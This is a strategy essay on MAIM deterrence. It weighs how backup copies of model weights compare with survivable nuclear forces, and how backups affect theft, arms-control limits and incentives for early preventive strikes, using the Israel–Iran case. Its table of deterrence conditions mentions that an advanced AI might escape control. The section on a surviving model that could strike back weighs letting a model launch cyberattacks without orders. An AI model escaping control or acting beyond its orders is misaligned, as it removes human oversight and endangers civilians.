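Theft leaves the owner with the model, so strictly speaking it is not denial. Khoja, commenting on the essay by Wildeford and Delaney, nevertheless calls it "arguably a type of maiming attack". He argues that a state's security depends more on the gap between its AI and its rival's than on how capable either one is. Like sabotage, theft narrows that gap, but it does so by helping the follower catch up instead of holding the leader back. Counting theft as maiming is a reasonable extension of MAIM if the rival fears domination. Theft doesn't help a rival that fears the owner will lose control of the system, because two states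 would then be running it.

Theft may not narrow the gap for long during an intelligence recursion, when, as Khoja notes, even a short lag can matter a great deal. A stolen model doesn't improve while the owner develops better ones, so the thief has to keep stealing or start its own recursion. Khoja lists harder-to-steal weights among the developments that would weaken the mutual vulnerability MAIM depends on. By that reasoning, SL5 security would rule out theft, a rival's less violent option, and leave it with sabotage.

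A thief short of compute also gains less. With identical weights and today's shares of compute, the United States could run roughly seven times as many agents as China. RAND says a thief needs only compute for inference and the model's architecture to use stolen weights. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief might infer it from them anyway. In 2024, RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

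Theft might therefore satisfy a Chinese government that wanted a particular capability, but not one that feared being outnumbered by American AI workers.

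## Comparing spread-out weights with nuclear forces that survive a first strike

Since the 1950s, nuclear planners have tried to make sure some of their weapons would survive a surprise attack. They have hidden missiles, spread them out and built more than an enemy could expect to hit. Keeping copies of a model in many places resembles this precaution, and Frelinger and Mueller draw on the Cold War when they recommend a more resilient AI ecosystem. The comparison works well for survival, but much less well for what the owner can do with whatever survives.

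### Wohlstetter and the second strike

Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that a large arsenal deters nobody if a surprise attack can destroy it, because an attacker cares about the weapons its victim will have left afterwards. He disagreed with the many Western writers of the late 1950s who believed that war between the superpowers had become nearly impossible because both had hydrogen bombs. Strategists now call weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate a second-strike force.

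One journalist claimed that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers stood at ten separate, heavily sheltered sites, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving. In the terms used earlier for copies of weights, d would be so close to 1 that spreading the bombers across ten sites would make almost no difference.

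Surviving the first strike was only one of six requirements for a retaliatory force. The force also had to be safe and affordable in peacetime, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there, and destroy its target even if the enemy had built shelters. A weapon that did well on one requirement often did badly on another. Submarines carrying Polaris missiles would be hard to find, but orders might not reach them, and missiles small enough to hide easily had less room for decoys.

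Wohlstetter doubted that spreading bombers out would be enough. A squadron cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, while a Soviet missile that could destroy it cost about $16 million. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of at least ten to one, so the defender could not protect its bombers through numbers alone.

### Whether nuclear forces can still survive

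Nuclear states have since protected their forces with hardened silos, concealment in submarines and on mobile launchers, and large numbers. In 2017, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that technology was eroding the first two protections, while arms reductions had weakened the third. Their Belfer Center summary, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, puts the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo at about 9% in 1985 and about 90% by 2017.

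Suppose an attacker aims two such warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeds or fails independently. About 166 silos survive if each warhead has a 9% chance of destroying its target, and about two survive if that chance is 90%. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, explains why accuracy also makes it more practical to fire twice at the same target. In the past, a warhead that missed could explode close enough to destroy the one following it. If none miss, the second warhead is needed only when the first fails in flight.

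Lieber and Press think hiding is becoming harder too. American forces struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991, but they now have better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors. Submarines have been vulnerable before. At times during the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea.

Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, object that past success against Soviet submarines is weak evidence about the safety of American ones. Lieber and Press do not estimate the important number, which is the greatest distance at which an enemy could hear an American submarine. Physics limits that distance however good the data processing becomes. Ludvik adds that secrecy prevents outsiders from knowing how vulnerable today's submarines are. He also notes that Lieber and Press admit their results for mobile missiles in North Korea do not carry over directly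 to countries as large as Russia or China.

Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, expect new technology to help both sides of this contest. Large constellations of small satellites could track mobile launchers, but they could also replace the few vulnerable satellites that now carry warnings and orders. Fetter and Sankaran doubt that any major power will gain a lasting ability to disarm its rivals, because a state that falls behind in one area will look for an advantage in another. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the researcher Sam Winter-Levy describes two ways an attacker could block retaliation without destroying the weapons: disabling the networks that carry launch orders, and building sufficiently good missile defences.

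Great powers can probably keep a second-strike force, but only through constant effort and expense. A developer can hide a copy of a model with much less effort and expense, and better satellites will not help an adversary find it.

### A missile and a copy compared

| | Nuclear missile | Copy of a model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more | Millions of dollars, plus a silo, launcher or submarine | A storage drive and somewhere to keep it |
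| Ease of hiding it | Possible at sea or on the move, at great expense | Easy |
| Whether rivals can count it | Roughly, because silos and shipyards are visible from space | No |
| Risk of theft | Very low, and the owner would notice | Serious, and the owner might not notice |
| What it needs in order to be used | A launch order, a crew and a way past defences | Chips, power, software, staff and any decryption key |
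| What it lets the owner do after an attack | Destroy something the attacker values | Use the model again |

Wohlstetter's cost comparison favors the defender when applied to weights. A drive that can hold Kimi K3 costs perhaps a few hundred dollars, and an attacker would spend far more than that finding and destroying it. An owner of weights can therefore stay ahead by adding sites, which Wohlstetter thought the US Air Force could not do. The main limit on this strategy is theft, which matters less for missiles because one stolen missile would leave the rest of an arsenal as useful as before.

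The United States and Russia each know roughly how many missile submarines the other has, even when they cannot find them at sea. This helps deterrence because each knows the other has a force worth fearing. Rivals cannot see each other's backup weights, so an owner who wants the backups to discourage an attack has to persuade the rival that they exist. This should not be hard, because weights are easy to copy.

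The most important difference for deterrence is that a surviving missile lets its owner punish the attacker, while a surviving copy only restores some of what the attacker destroyed. A model's owner can therefore use backups to deter a state that wants to take the model away only by making an attack futile, which is called deterrence by denial.

A formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to show how much weaker this is. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the victim, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of acting. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than:

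V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose an attacker loses 10 units of value by striking and another 1,000 if the victim retaliates, and the strike has a 50% chance of disarming the victim. The attacker comes out ahead on average only if disarming the victim is worth more than 1,020 units. If the chance falls to 10%, it has to be worth more than 9,100.

If the target is a model with backups and the victim cannot retaliate, D is zero and the threshold is just I/π. An attack that costs 10 units and has a 50% chance of destroying every copy is worthwhile for any prize above 20. With fifty independent sites, the chance falls to the 0.5% calculated earlier and the threshold rises to 2,000. Backups can therefore discourage an expensive attack, but they do much less to discourage a cheap one. If the attacker can try malware for 0.1 units, the threshold is back to 20, even at 0.5%. Backups also do little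 to deter an attacker who only wants a few months' delay.

In practice, D would not be zero for an attack on the United States or China, because both have nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer risking American AI dominance to risking that response. But the threat comes from the nuclear weapons, and would be the same if the United States had no backups.

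*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the loser of a race to human-level AI would have no second strike, because the winner would dominate it in every domain. Backups would not help the loser much, since they would preserve only the second-best model. Wildeford and Delaney doubt the paper's assumption because they think states could probably harden their nuclear forces enough to keep a credible second strike against a rival with better AI.

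### A surviving model that could strike back

The distinction between punishing and restoring is less clear if the model is itself a weapon. Suppose an attack destroys a country's largest data centers, but engineers load a copy from a vault onto a few surviving servers and direct it to break into the attacker's power grid and banks. A single server might run dozens of AI hackers, according to the earlier estimates. The copy would help its owner punish the attacker, so a rival that expected this would have to add the reprisal to D.

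In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr similarly recommends that states disperse, hide and duplicate parts of their AI systems, and preserve an ability to retaliate "across a wide range of tools". An AI system that could carry out cyberattacks might be one of those tools.

Wohlstetter's hurdles are a good test of how reliably a backup copy of the weights could be used to retaliate. The copy would easily survive a first strike. In the confusion afterwards, the people holding it would need authority to act, working servers and enough key shares to decrypt the file. They would also need a network path to their targets, which an attacker expecting a reprisal could cut, and a way past defences that the attacker could have improved beforehand. A rival with an equally good model could look for the same software flaws and fix them, and one that had stolen this model could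 practise against it.

Even a successful cyberattack might do only temporary damage. Maersk took nine days to restore its domain controllers after NotPetya. Losing a power grid would be much worse, but still far less serious than losing a city to a nuclear weapon.

The threat would also be hard to demonstrate. A state can test a missile in public without losing the capability, but if it shows a rival which systems it can break into, the rival will repair them. Letting the model act without orders after an attack would be the quickest way to guarantee a reprisal, but it would create a risk of accidental war. In discussing his first hurdle, Wohlstetter similarly warned that extreme decentralisation of control over weapons could cause accidents.

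A stored model is therefore currently an unreliable second-strike force. Its owner also might not need that copy, since an older model or a downloaded open one could carry out attacks too. Stored models would be much more comparable to missiles if AI-directed cyberattacks could do lasting damage to a whole country and defenders using AI could not keep up.

### Seven conditions and a reply

The dispute over MAIM is partly about whether nuclear deterrence is the right standard for judging it. Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that they think made nuclear deterrence work and check whether MAIM meets each one.

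| Condition in nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney's view of MAIM |
|---|---|
| There is a clear red line | Missing: AI progress is gradual, with no step as unmistakable as a launch |
| States can see an attack coming | Missing: states may hide projects or misjudge a rival's AI |
| States know who attacked | Missing: AI could help an attacker imitate someone else |
| The means of retaliation survive | Doubtful: nobody knows what future AI-enabled attacks could do |
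| Retaliation will very probably work | Doubtful: developers can rebuild or move their projects |
| States keep control of their weapons | Doubtful: an advanced AI system might escape control |
| Both sides understand the situation | Missing: states do not yet operate by MAIM's rules |

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of this criticism judges MAIM by the standards of retaliation, when it depends on preemption. A state sabotages a rival's project because the project threatens it, without waiting for an attack, so it does not need forces that can survive one. The prospect of sabotage can also deter a state from pursuing a risky project even if it could never identify the saboteur.

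*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that red lines can work without being exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. The paper's main red line for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is an intelligence recursion.

This reply shows that the conditions about attribution and surviving forces do not apply to MAIM, but it leaves open whether the attack would work, which matters even more for preemption than for retaliation. A nuclear retaliation that destroyed only half its targets would still be a catastrophe for the other side, while sabotage that destroyed half the copies of a model would leave the target with the model. MAIM's supporters do not have to meet the test of a secure second strike, but they still have to show that the target cannot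 recover.

Their choice of recursion as the red line helps them here, because a recursion needs a great many chips as well as a model. Hendrycks, quoted in Abecassis's MIRI essay, says that a recursion would probably take months and that other states could detect and disrupt it. If so, an attack on the chips could interrupt the recursion even if every backup survived. Abecassis reports that others think a recursion could happen too quickly for anyone to respond.

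### Why protecting weights can be destabilising

Mutual assured destruction relied on each side having missiles that the other could not destroy. Neither side could then win by striking first, and neither had to fire at the first sign of danger for fear of losing its missiles. It also relied on neither side being able to protect its cities, which gave both a great deal to lose.

Under MAIM, AI projects take the place of the cities. Each state leaves its project open to sabotage, and its rivals can tolerate the project because they know they could stop it. Backups protect what is supposed to stay exposed, so their closest Cold War equivalent is the bomb shelter, though they look more like a submarine fleet. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons could kill half the people in a city of 900,000 without shelters. With good shelters the attacker would need about 60, and with shelters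 deep in rock it might need over a thousand. Protection on that scale would weaken a threat of retaliation, just as backups weaken a threat of sabotage.

An offline copy defeats malware that deletes files, but it does not protect a data center from missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects came to resist cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would rest on the threat of ballistic attack alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Backups make that outcome more likely because they make milder attacks less useful. MAIM's advice against provocative hardening might apply to a data center inside a mountain, but it is less relevant to a drive in a vault, which a rival would probably never see.

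Mazarr writes that "MAIM inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD" because the Cold War peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM would make such strikes a permanent threat. He also doubts that the threat is credible, since neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He proposes instead that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI progress and make their own systems resilient enough that an attack would have little point. Backups would help stabilize this arrangement.

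The two sides disagree mainly about what a surviving project would lead to. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single advance gives one country total dominance. If he is right, a rival can live with a model it cannot destroy, just as it lives with submarines it cannot find. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one within months or years. In that case, a protected project would be more like a first-strike weapon whose construction nobody else could stop. Mazarr accepts that states might act on this fear even if his forecast is correct.

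### Limits on copies and the ABM Treaty

States have agreed to stay vulnerable before. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile defence sites each, with no more than 100 interceptors at either, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. Under these limits, neither side could expect to shoot down a full retaliatory attack. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

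A similar agreement on AI might limit each developer to a few declared copies of its most capable model. At d = 0.9, reducing the number of sites from fifty to three would raise the chance that an attack destroys every copy from 0.5% to 73%. Developers might accept some limit anyway, because security guidance already recommends keeping weights in few places. But the limit would expose the model to fires, malware and attackers outside the agreement, as well as to the other party. Lieber and Press raise the related objection that nuclear arms reductions leave an attacker with fewer targets to destroy.

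The bigger difficulty is verifying a limit on copies. A nationwide missile defence needs enormous radars that take years to build. When the Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow it, American satellites detected it in 1983, before it was operating, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation. A developer could break a limit on copies in the 21 minutes it takes to send Kimi K3 over a fast link, and satellites would not detect the transfer. Inspectors could check the declared copies but would find it very hard to prove that there were no others.

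Small violations would also matter much more under a limit on copies than they did under the ABM Treaty. Ten hidden interceptors would have made almost no difference to an attack by thousands of warheads, so the treaty could work despite some uncertainty. But one hidden copy of a model can defeat the whole purpose of a limit on copies. Each side would suspect the other of keeping one, and would have good reason to keep one itself.

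Compute is the nearest equivalent to the treaty's radars. Large data centers are expensive, slow to build and visible from above, so an agreement could limit their size, require them to stay above ground, or keep the most powerful chips at declared sites. Such an agreement would leave the copies alone but preserve each side's ability to stop the other from running them on a large scale. That might be enough to restrain an intelligence recursion, but not a model that can do serious harm from a single server.

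## How a closing window changes the decision to attack

A state that could destroy a rival's AI model at any time could wait to see whether the model turned out to be dangerous. Backups take away that option. Once the rival has made them, the state has little reason to attack the weights. But a state that expects backups has a reason to attack before they are made, on weaker evidence of danger than it would otherwise want.

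### Why states fight over a future loss

War destroys things both sides value, so both should nearly always prefer some settlement to fighting. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon set out several reasons why rational states might fight anyway. One is that when the balance of power is shifting, the rising state can promise to respect today's settlement, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is stronger. The declining state may start a preventive war, even if it expects no attack, because it fears the terms it would have to accept later.

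Robert Powell, another political scientist, showed that whether a shift in power leads to war depends on its size and speed. Suppose two states are dividing something that yields 100 units a year for two years. If they fight, each loses 10 units, and the winner takes everything from then on. This year the declining state has a 70% chance of winning, so fighting is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 units to it. If its chance will fall to 10% next year, fighting then will be worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0, and the rising state will have no need to offer it anything. Even if the rising state gave up all 100 units this year, the declining state would do better by fighting now. If its chance will fall only to 60%, it can expect at least 50 units next year, so an offer of 80 or more this year prevents war.

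A state that is about to finish a very powerful AI system has the same trouble making promises. *Against racing to AGI* lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AI race, and describes it as most plausible when a developer cannot credibly promise not to use its system to dominate others. Delaney suggests that the United States could make such a promise by writing into its AI's rules that the AI must not help overthrow foreign governments, and must block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. But Delaney doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit, and Beijing would have to trust that the rule was in place.

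As the rival grows stronger, its backups also take away one of the attacker's ways of stopping it. This loss can happen quickly, because a developer can send a copy of its weights to another city in less than an hour, and by Powell's reasoning that speed is itself a danger.

### Attack now or wait

A simple calculation shows how backups can change the decision. Suppose a state thinks there is a chance q that a rival's project will prove dangerous. It can attack now, at cost c, with a chance p₁ of stopping the project. Or it can wait until it knows whether the project is dangerous and attack only if it is, at the same cost but with a chance of success p₂. If nobody stops a dangerous system, the state loses L. Its expected losses are:

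Attack now: c + q(1 − p₁)L

Wait: q[c + (1 − p₂)L]

Attacking now is therefore better when:

q(p₁ − p₂)L > (1 − q)c

The left side is the gain from attacking while the odds are better, and the right side is the expected loss from attacking a project that would have been harmless.

Let q = 0.3, p₁ = 0.7, c = 10 and L = 100. The expected loss from attacking now is 19. If a later attack would still have a 60% chance of success (p₂ = 0.6), the expected loss from waiting is 15, so the state waits. If backups cut that chance to 10%, the expected loss from waiting rises to 30, so the state attacks now. The state switches from waiting to attacking when p₂ falls below about 0.47.

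| Chance that a later attack succeeds | Expected loss from waiting | Attacking now is better if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15 | 50% |
| 50% | 18 | 33% |
| 40% | 21 | 25% |
| 20% | 27 | 17% |
| 10% | 30 | 14% |

The last column is more worrying. If an attack would still have a 60% chance of success later, the state attacks early only if it thinks the project is more likely than not to be dangerous. If that chance falls to 10%, a one-in-seven probability that the project is dangerous is enough, and six out of seven attacks made at that probability would hit a harmless project.

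At 10%, a later attack would lose the state 10 units and save it 10 on average, so the state would gain nothing by attacking later. Further backups would not change its choice, because it is already choosing between attacking now and never attacking.

An early attack makes sense only because p₁ is well above p₂. Suppose the project had been hard to disrupt from the start, with p₁ at 0.2 and p₂ at 0.1. The state would lose 10 units by attacking now and reduce the expected loss by only 6, so it would leave the project alone. It can also wait if the project will still be exposed next year. MAIM's advice to keep projects open to sabotage and Mazarr's advice to make them resilient could therefore both remove the incentive to strike early. The danger comes from a project that is exposed today but will be safe next month. A developer creates this situation if it trains a model on one campus, keeps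 no checkpoints elsewhere, and then distributes the finished weights. Regular off-site checkpoints narrow the window gradually, so the state faces no single deadline for attacking.

Whether p₂ falls as low as 0.1 depends on what the attacker fears. A state worried about an intelligence recursion can often wait, because it could still attack the data centers later. But if it is worried about a cyberweapon that runs on one server, it may not have another chance to act.

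The calculation's largest omission is the victim's response. When the window is about to close completely, attacking now makes sense only if the total cost is less than q × p₁ × L, or 21 units in this example. The attack itself costs 10, so more than 11 units of expected damage from retaliation would rule it out. If retaliation would do 1,000 units of damage to the attacker, a chance of just over 1% is enough. Between nuclear-armed states, the risk of retaliation could easily outweigh everything else in the calculation. That risk may also be higher for an early attack, because the attacker has less evidence to show its allies or the victim's.

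The calculation also assumes that waiting will reveal whether the project is dangerous, but it may not. It treats success as all or nothing, whereas most attacks on AI projects would only delay them. A rival that expects an early attack may also rush to make backups or hide the project better, and the attacker would see either step as a sign that time was running out.

### Israel, Iran and the zone of immunity

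Israel faced a similar decision about Iran's nuclear programme. In November 2011, Ehud Barak, then the defence minister, told CNN that Iran was entering a "zone of immunity". Makovsky (2011), in *Israel's Closing Window to Strike Iran*, quotes his explanation that the Iranians were "widening the redundancy of their plan, making it spread over many more sites". The Forward's *Iran Only Year Away From Bomb* also quotes him as mentioning "many more hidden elements". He thought nobody would be able to do anything practical about the programme after about nine months.

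Barak was more careful in an interview with TIME (2012). He described entering the zone as a gradual process in which the ability to cause a significant delay was slipping away. He added that Israel had less time to decide than the United States, whose military capabilities were much greater. Different attackers can therefore face different windows for the same programme, and the weakest has to decide first. Hendrycks and Khoja have a similar worry about AI, that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

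In *What is the zone of immunity?*, written for the British defence institute RUSI, Shashank Joshi criticised the idea of a point after which an attack could no longer "derail" Iran's nuclear programme. If "derail" meant ending the programme for good, he argued, Iran was already immune, since America's top general had said that an Israeli attack would delay the programme but probably not destroy it. If it meant delaying the programme, nobody could say when the window closed without first saying how long a delay was enough. Joshi concluded that the phrase "zone of immunity" was mainly a rhetorical device, partly meant to persuade allies to tighten sanctions. The window for denial of an AI model is ambiguous in the same way, because it closes at different times for attackers who need different delays.

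Israel did not attack in those years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel abuzz over reports that attacks on Iran were planned, abandoned* (2015), Barak later described three occasions between 2010 and 2012 when plans for a strike fell through. *Restraining an Ally* (2018) recounts that Washington had feared an Israeli attack could start a regional war.

Israel attacked in June 2025, almost thirteen years after Barak's deadline, and bombed Iranian nuclear sites for 12 days. The United States joined the campaign on 22 June. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, whose exact location and condition are unclear. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

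Barak's forecast was therefore far too pessimistic if success meant wrecking the plants, though Israel had American help in the end. He may have been right if success also required destroying Iran's most valuable material, which seems to have survived.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes for the United Nations, estimated that just before the 2025 attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. Weapons usually need about 90%. In June 2026 the agency could give no information about the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts (IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026)). In February 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the stockpile was still buried under the bombed sites and was enough for up to a dozen nuclear devices (Iran International's *Iran uranium stockpile could yield 'maybe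 a dozen' bombs* (2026)). But satellite images from around that time showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of the uranium, though this does not prove that anyone moved it.

A June 2026 memorandum between the United States and Iran called on Tehran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Inspectors have not confirmed that this happened. In November, four Western governments complained that the IAEA had lacked continuous knowledge of the stockpile for about 18 months. Iran International and Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) both describe inspectors' lack of access.

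The attacks contributed to this ignorance. The IAEA had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms before the bombing began. It then withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and within days Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. A state that attacks an AI project should expect its rival to respond similarly, by cutting off visits and talks and moving whatever survived. The attacker would then have worse information when deciding whether to attack again.

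Like a set of weights, the uranium is small enough to move and hide, and it is most useful with large machinery that an attacker can find and destroy. Christine Wormuth, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), judged that the 2025 strikes had largely succeeded in disrupting enrichment and keeping Iran from its buried uranium. That kind of denial leaves the uranium intact, much like leaving a rival with its weights but no chips. It lasts only as long as the tunnels stay blocked and Iran lacks centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, some centrifuges likely survived.

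The main difference is that nobody can copy uranium. If an attacker destroys half of Iran's stockpile, Iran has half as much, whereas a developer that loses half its copies still has the whole model. Uranium also leaves an attacker more time to react. Joshi estimated in 2012 that Iran would need about a year to make a usable device even after it had enough weapons-grade material, while engineers can run finished weights as soon as they have a server ready. On the other hand, uranium keeps its value indefinitely, and a model may be out of date in two years. A hidden stockpile is therefore a good analogy for a model that needs large numbers of chips to be dangerous. If a model can do serious harm from a single server, the attacker is in a worse position than in the Iranian case.

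### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and Khoja think an intelligence recursion would be slow enough to serve as the main red line. They write that, in most projections, it would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to act. If that line proved too late, the inspections they propose could help states agree on earlier lines with wider safety margins. They accept some vagueness in red lines because laws with vague words like "reasonable" still restrain people, and because states can clarify what they mean through talks or early, mild sabotage.

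Abecassis objects that a recursion is about the last point at which anyone could react. The gap between letting AI systems write software and having them build a decisive weapon might be very short. A developer could also approach the line in steps so small that no single one justified an attack. Moving the line back to the abilities that make recursion possible does not help much, because those abilities improve along with ordinary ones such as programming.

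Abecassis therefore prefers to set the limit at advanced chip fabrication or the concentration of compute, well before anyone has trained the model. An attack at that stage has a high chance of success, since a half-built data center has no backup. But q is lower, because most chips would never have run anything dangerous, and the attack would do more harm, because the same chips do much useful work. Abecassis accepts that such a regime would delay some of the benefits of AI. The limit makes more sense as an agreement that states monitor than as grounds for bombing a chip factory.

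The choice between these lines depends partly on backups. If the danger comes from a recursion that takes a year, surviving weights matter less than surviving data centers, and Hendrycks and Khoja's line leaves time to attack them. If the recursion takes weeks, or the danger comes from a model that needs few chips, an attacker who waited for that line would act after the window had closed.

Jacob Stokes, a former American national security official, takes up the question of timing in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which the Center for a New American Security published in August. The report concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs as well as people at a wide variety of tasks. It divides the future of American and Chinese competition into four phases:

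- both states are pursuing AGI
- one of them is on the cusp of it
- one has it and the other does not
- both have it

Stokes warns that the phases could blur together if the arrival of AGI is gradual or hard to observe. He recommends that the United States hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also wants the country to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, which would give players in the exercise information for their decisions.

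Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, presents this as a call to prepare for bombing Chinese data centers. An exercise is much milder than that, and it might well persuade the participants not to intervene. But the report does discuss sabotage. In a passage Wilkins quotes, Stokes raises the possibility that a lagging state might infiltrate or hack the leading state's systems, and that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

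Surviving copies make the step from the second phase to the third especially important. While China was on the cusp, an American attack might still prevent it from finishing a model. Once China had the model, the weights would probably be in several places. Stokes also recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first, which suits that situation better. An exercise could usefully include a moment when the American players learn that China may have made an off-site copy but cannot confirm it.

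It is far from certain that states would carry out such attacks. Delaney puts the chance of MAIM at about 25%, taking China as the attacker, by multiplying three estimates: a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that, if so, it would attack American AI projects, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war.

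Delaney's 25% is better read as the chance that China delays AI by at least six months and the United States then gives way. Delaney describes it as the chance that these dynamics cause a delay of that length, but the second step already requires Chinese attacks to have caused one, so the first two steps alone imply a 42% chance of such a delay. The probabilities of the three steps are one researcher's judgment, and Delaney multiplies them as though they were largely independent.

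Backups could move the last two figures in opposite directions. China might attack sooner if it saw the window closing, and the United States might be less willing to back down if it still had its model. If the second figure rose to 80% and the third fell to 45%, the product would still be 25%, but the chance of damaging attacks would rise from 42% to 56%.

### Reasons not to attack at all

The most serious objection is that an attack could escalate. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with one another, and a missile strike on American or Chinese soil would risk starting one. Delaney points out that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so the victim could mistake a limited attack for something much larger. It might see a strike on a data center that also served its armed forces as the start of a general war.

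The attacker would also be acting on weak evidence. An analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations made this point about Iran when Barak was speaking of the zone of immunity. An attack before Iran entered the zone would hit a latent capability that might eventually lead to a weapon, when Iran might never have decided to build one. The problem is worse for an attack on an AI model before training ends. The IAEA was at least measuring Iran's uranium, while even a model's developers may not know what it will be able to do.

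A state that is behind may also be able to catch up, by its own research or by theft. Delaney notes that if the state could still steal weights well into a recursion, and had the compute to use them, the leader might never get far enough ahead to dominate it. Stokes thinks that being first to AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because the winner would still have to turn AGI into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost. If either is right, L, the loss from leaving the project alone, is smaller. In the earlier calculation, if L fell from 100 to below about 48, the state would do best never to attack, even with the window about to close.

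The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend would also reduce L. It is less demanding for intelligence agencies because they would not have to identify the right moment to strike. But resilience offers little protection if a recursion would give one state overwhelming power, so anyone who thinks that outcome is likely will find this approach hard to accept.

### Announcing backups or hiding them

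A spy might report that a developer had sent its weights to another site, but no spy could establish that nobody had ever made such a copy. After training ends, the attacker can therefore only become less confident over time that no copy exists, and that may be enough to change its decision. Suppose a later strike would have a 90% chance of destroying the original site, and the attacker thinks there is an even chance that a copy will have left by then. Its overall chance of success is 45%, just below the 47% threshold under which attacking now is better in the earlier example. A state could therefore start a war because it expects its rival to make backups, even if the rival has not yet made any.

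The attacker could also make the opposite mistake and attack a model whose weights were already backed up elsewhere. Both sides would then suffer the consequences of an attack that achieved nothing. The defender can reduce this danger by making it known that backups exist.

A developer should copy its weights to several places before announcing that it has done so, because a rival has a reason to hold back if the copies already exist, but a reason to attack sooner if they are due next month. Better still, the developer should make off-site copies routinely from the first day of training, so that no announcement marks a sudden change.

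It should not say where the copies are, because even a trusted inspector might pass the locations on. According to Israel National News, Iran's mission in Vienna made this complaint about nuclear inspections, arguing that it had no assurance that information given to inspectors would not be used in future military operations.

The enrichment plant at Isfahan shows the advantage and the drawback of admitting that something exists while keeping its location secret. Iran declared the plant to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning, and they have not visited since. As of November 2026, the agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, and called itself "increasingly concerned", Reuters reports. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets, so secrecy may not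 have protected it, and secrecy has made other governments more suspicious. A developer that declared its backups but hid their location might likewise protect its model but also convince its rival that it was planning something.

The suspicion may be milder for AI, because any sensible company keeps backups and a rival would assume so. A public statement about backups would then add little information, and would mainly serve to correct a rival that had assumed there were none.

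### From denial to punishment

If an attacker can no longer expect to destroy a rival's model, it has to threaten some other harm to discourage the rival from building one. That harm has to be greater the harder the weights are to destroy. Suppose a state values a finished system at 100 units and expects an attack on the project. If the attack has a 70% chance of success, the project is worth 30 units on average, and the threat of a further penalty above 30 makes it not worth pursuing. If backups cut the chance of success to 10%, the project is worth 90 units on average, and the penalty has to exceed 90.

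Abecassis expects MAIM to move in this direction because he doubts that the prospect of delay alone would deter a state with so much at stake. He thinks MAIM's plans for inspection create a similar pressure. States need inspections to know when a rival has crossed the line, but they are supposed to get those inspections by threatening to attack when it does. A state could instead demand inspections under threat of broader attacks, but its rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

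Hendrycks and Khoja hope that a clear series of steps would make a rival stop long before this point. They write that if the rival kept hardening its project anyway, other states could justifiably consider "sober next steps". They do not say what these next steps would be, but sabotage would have failed by then, so the remaining options would mostly be punishment or war.

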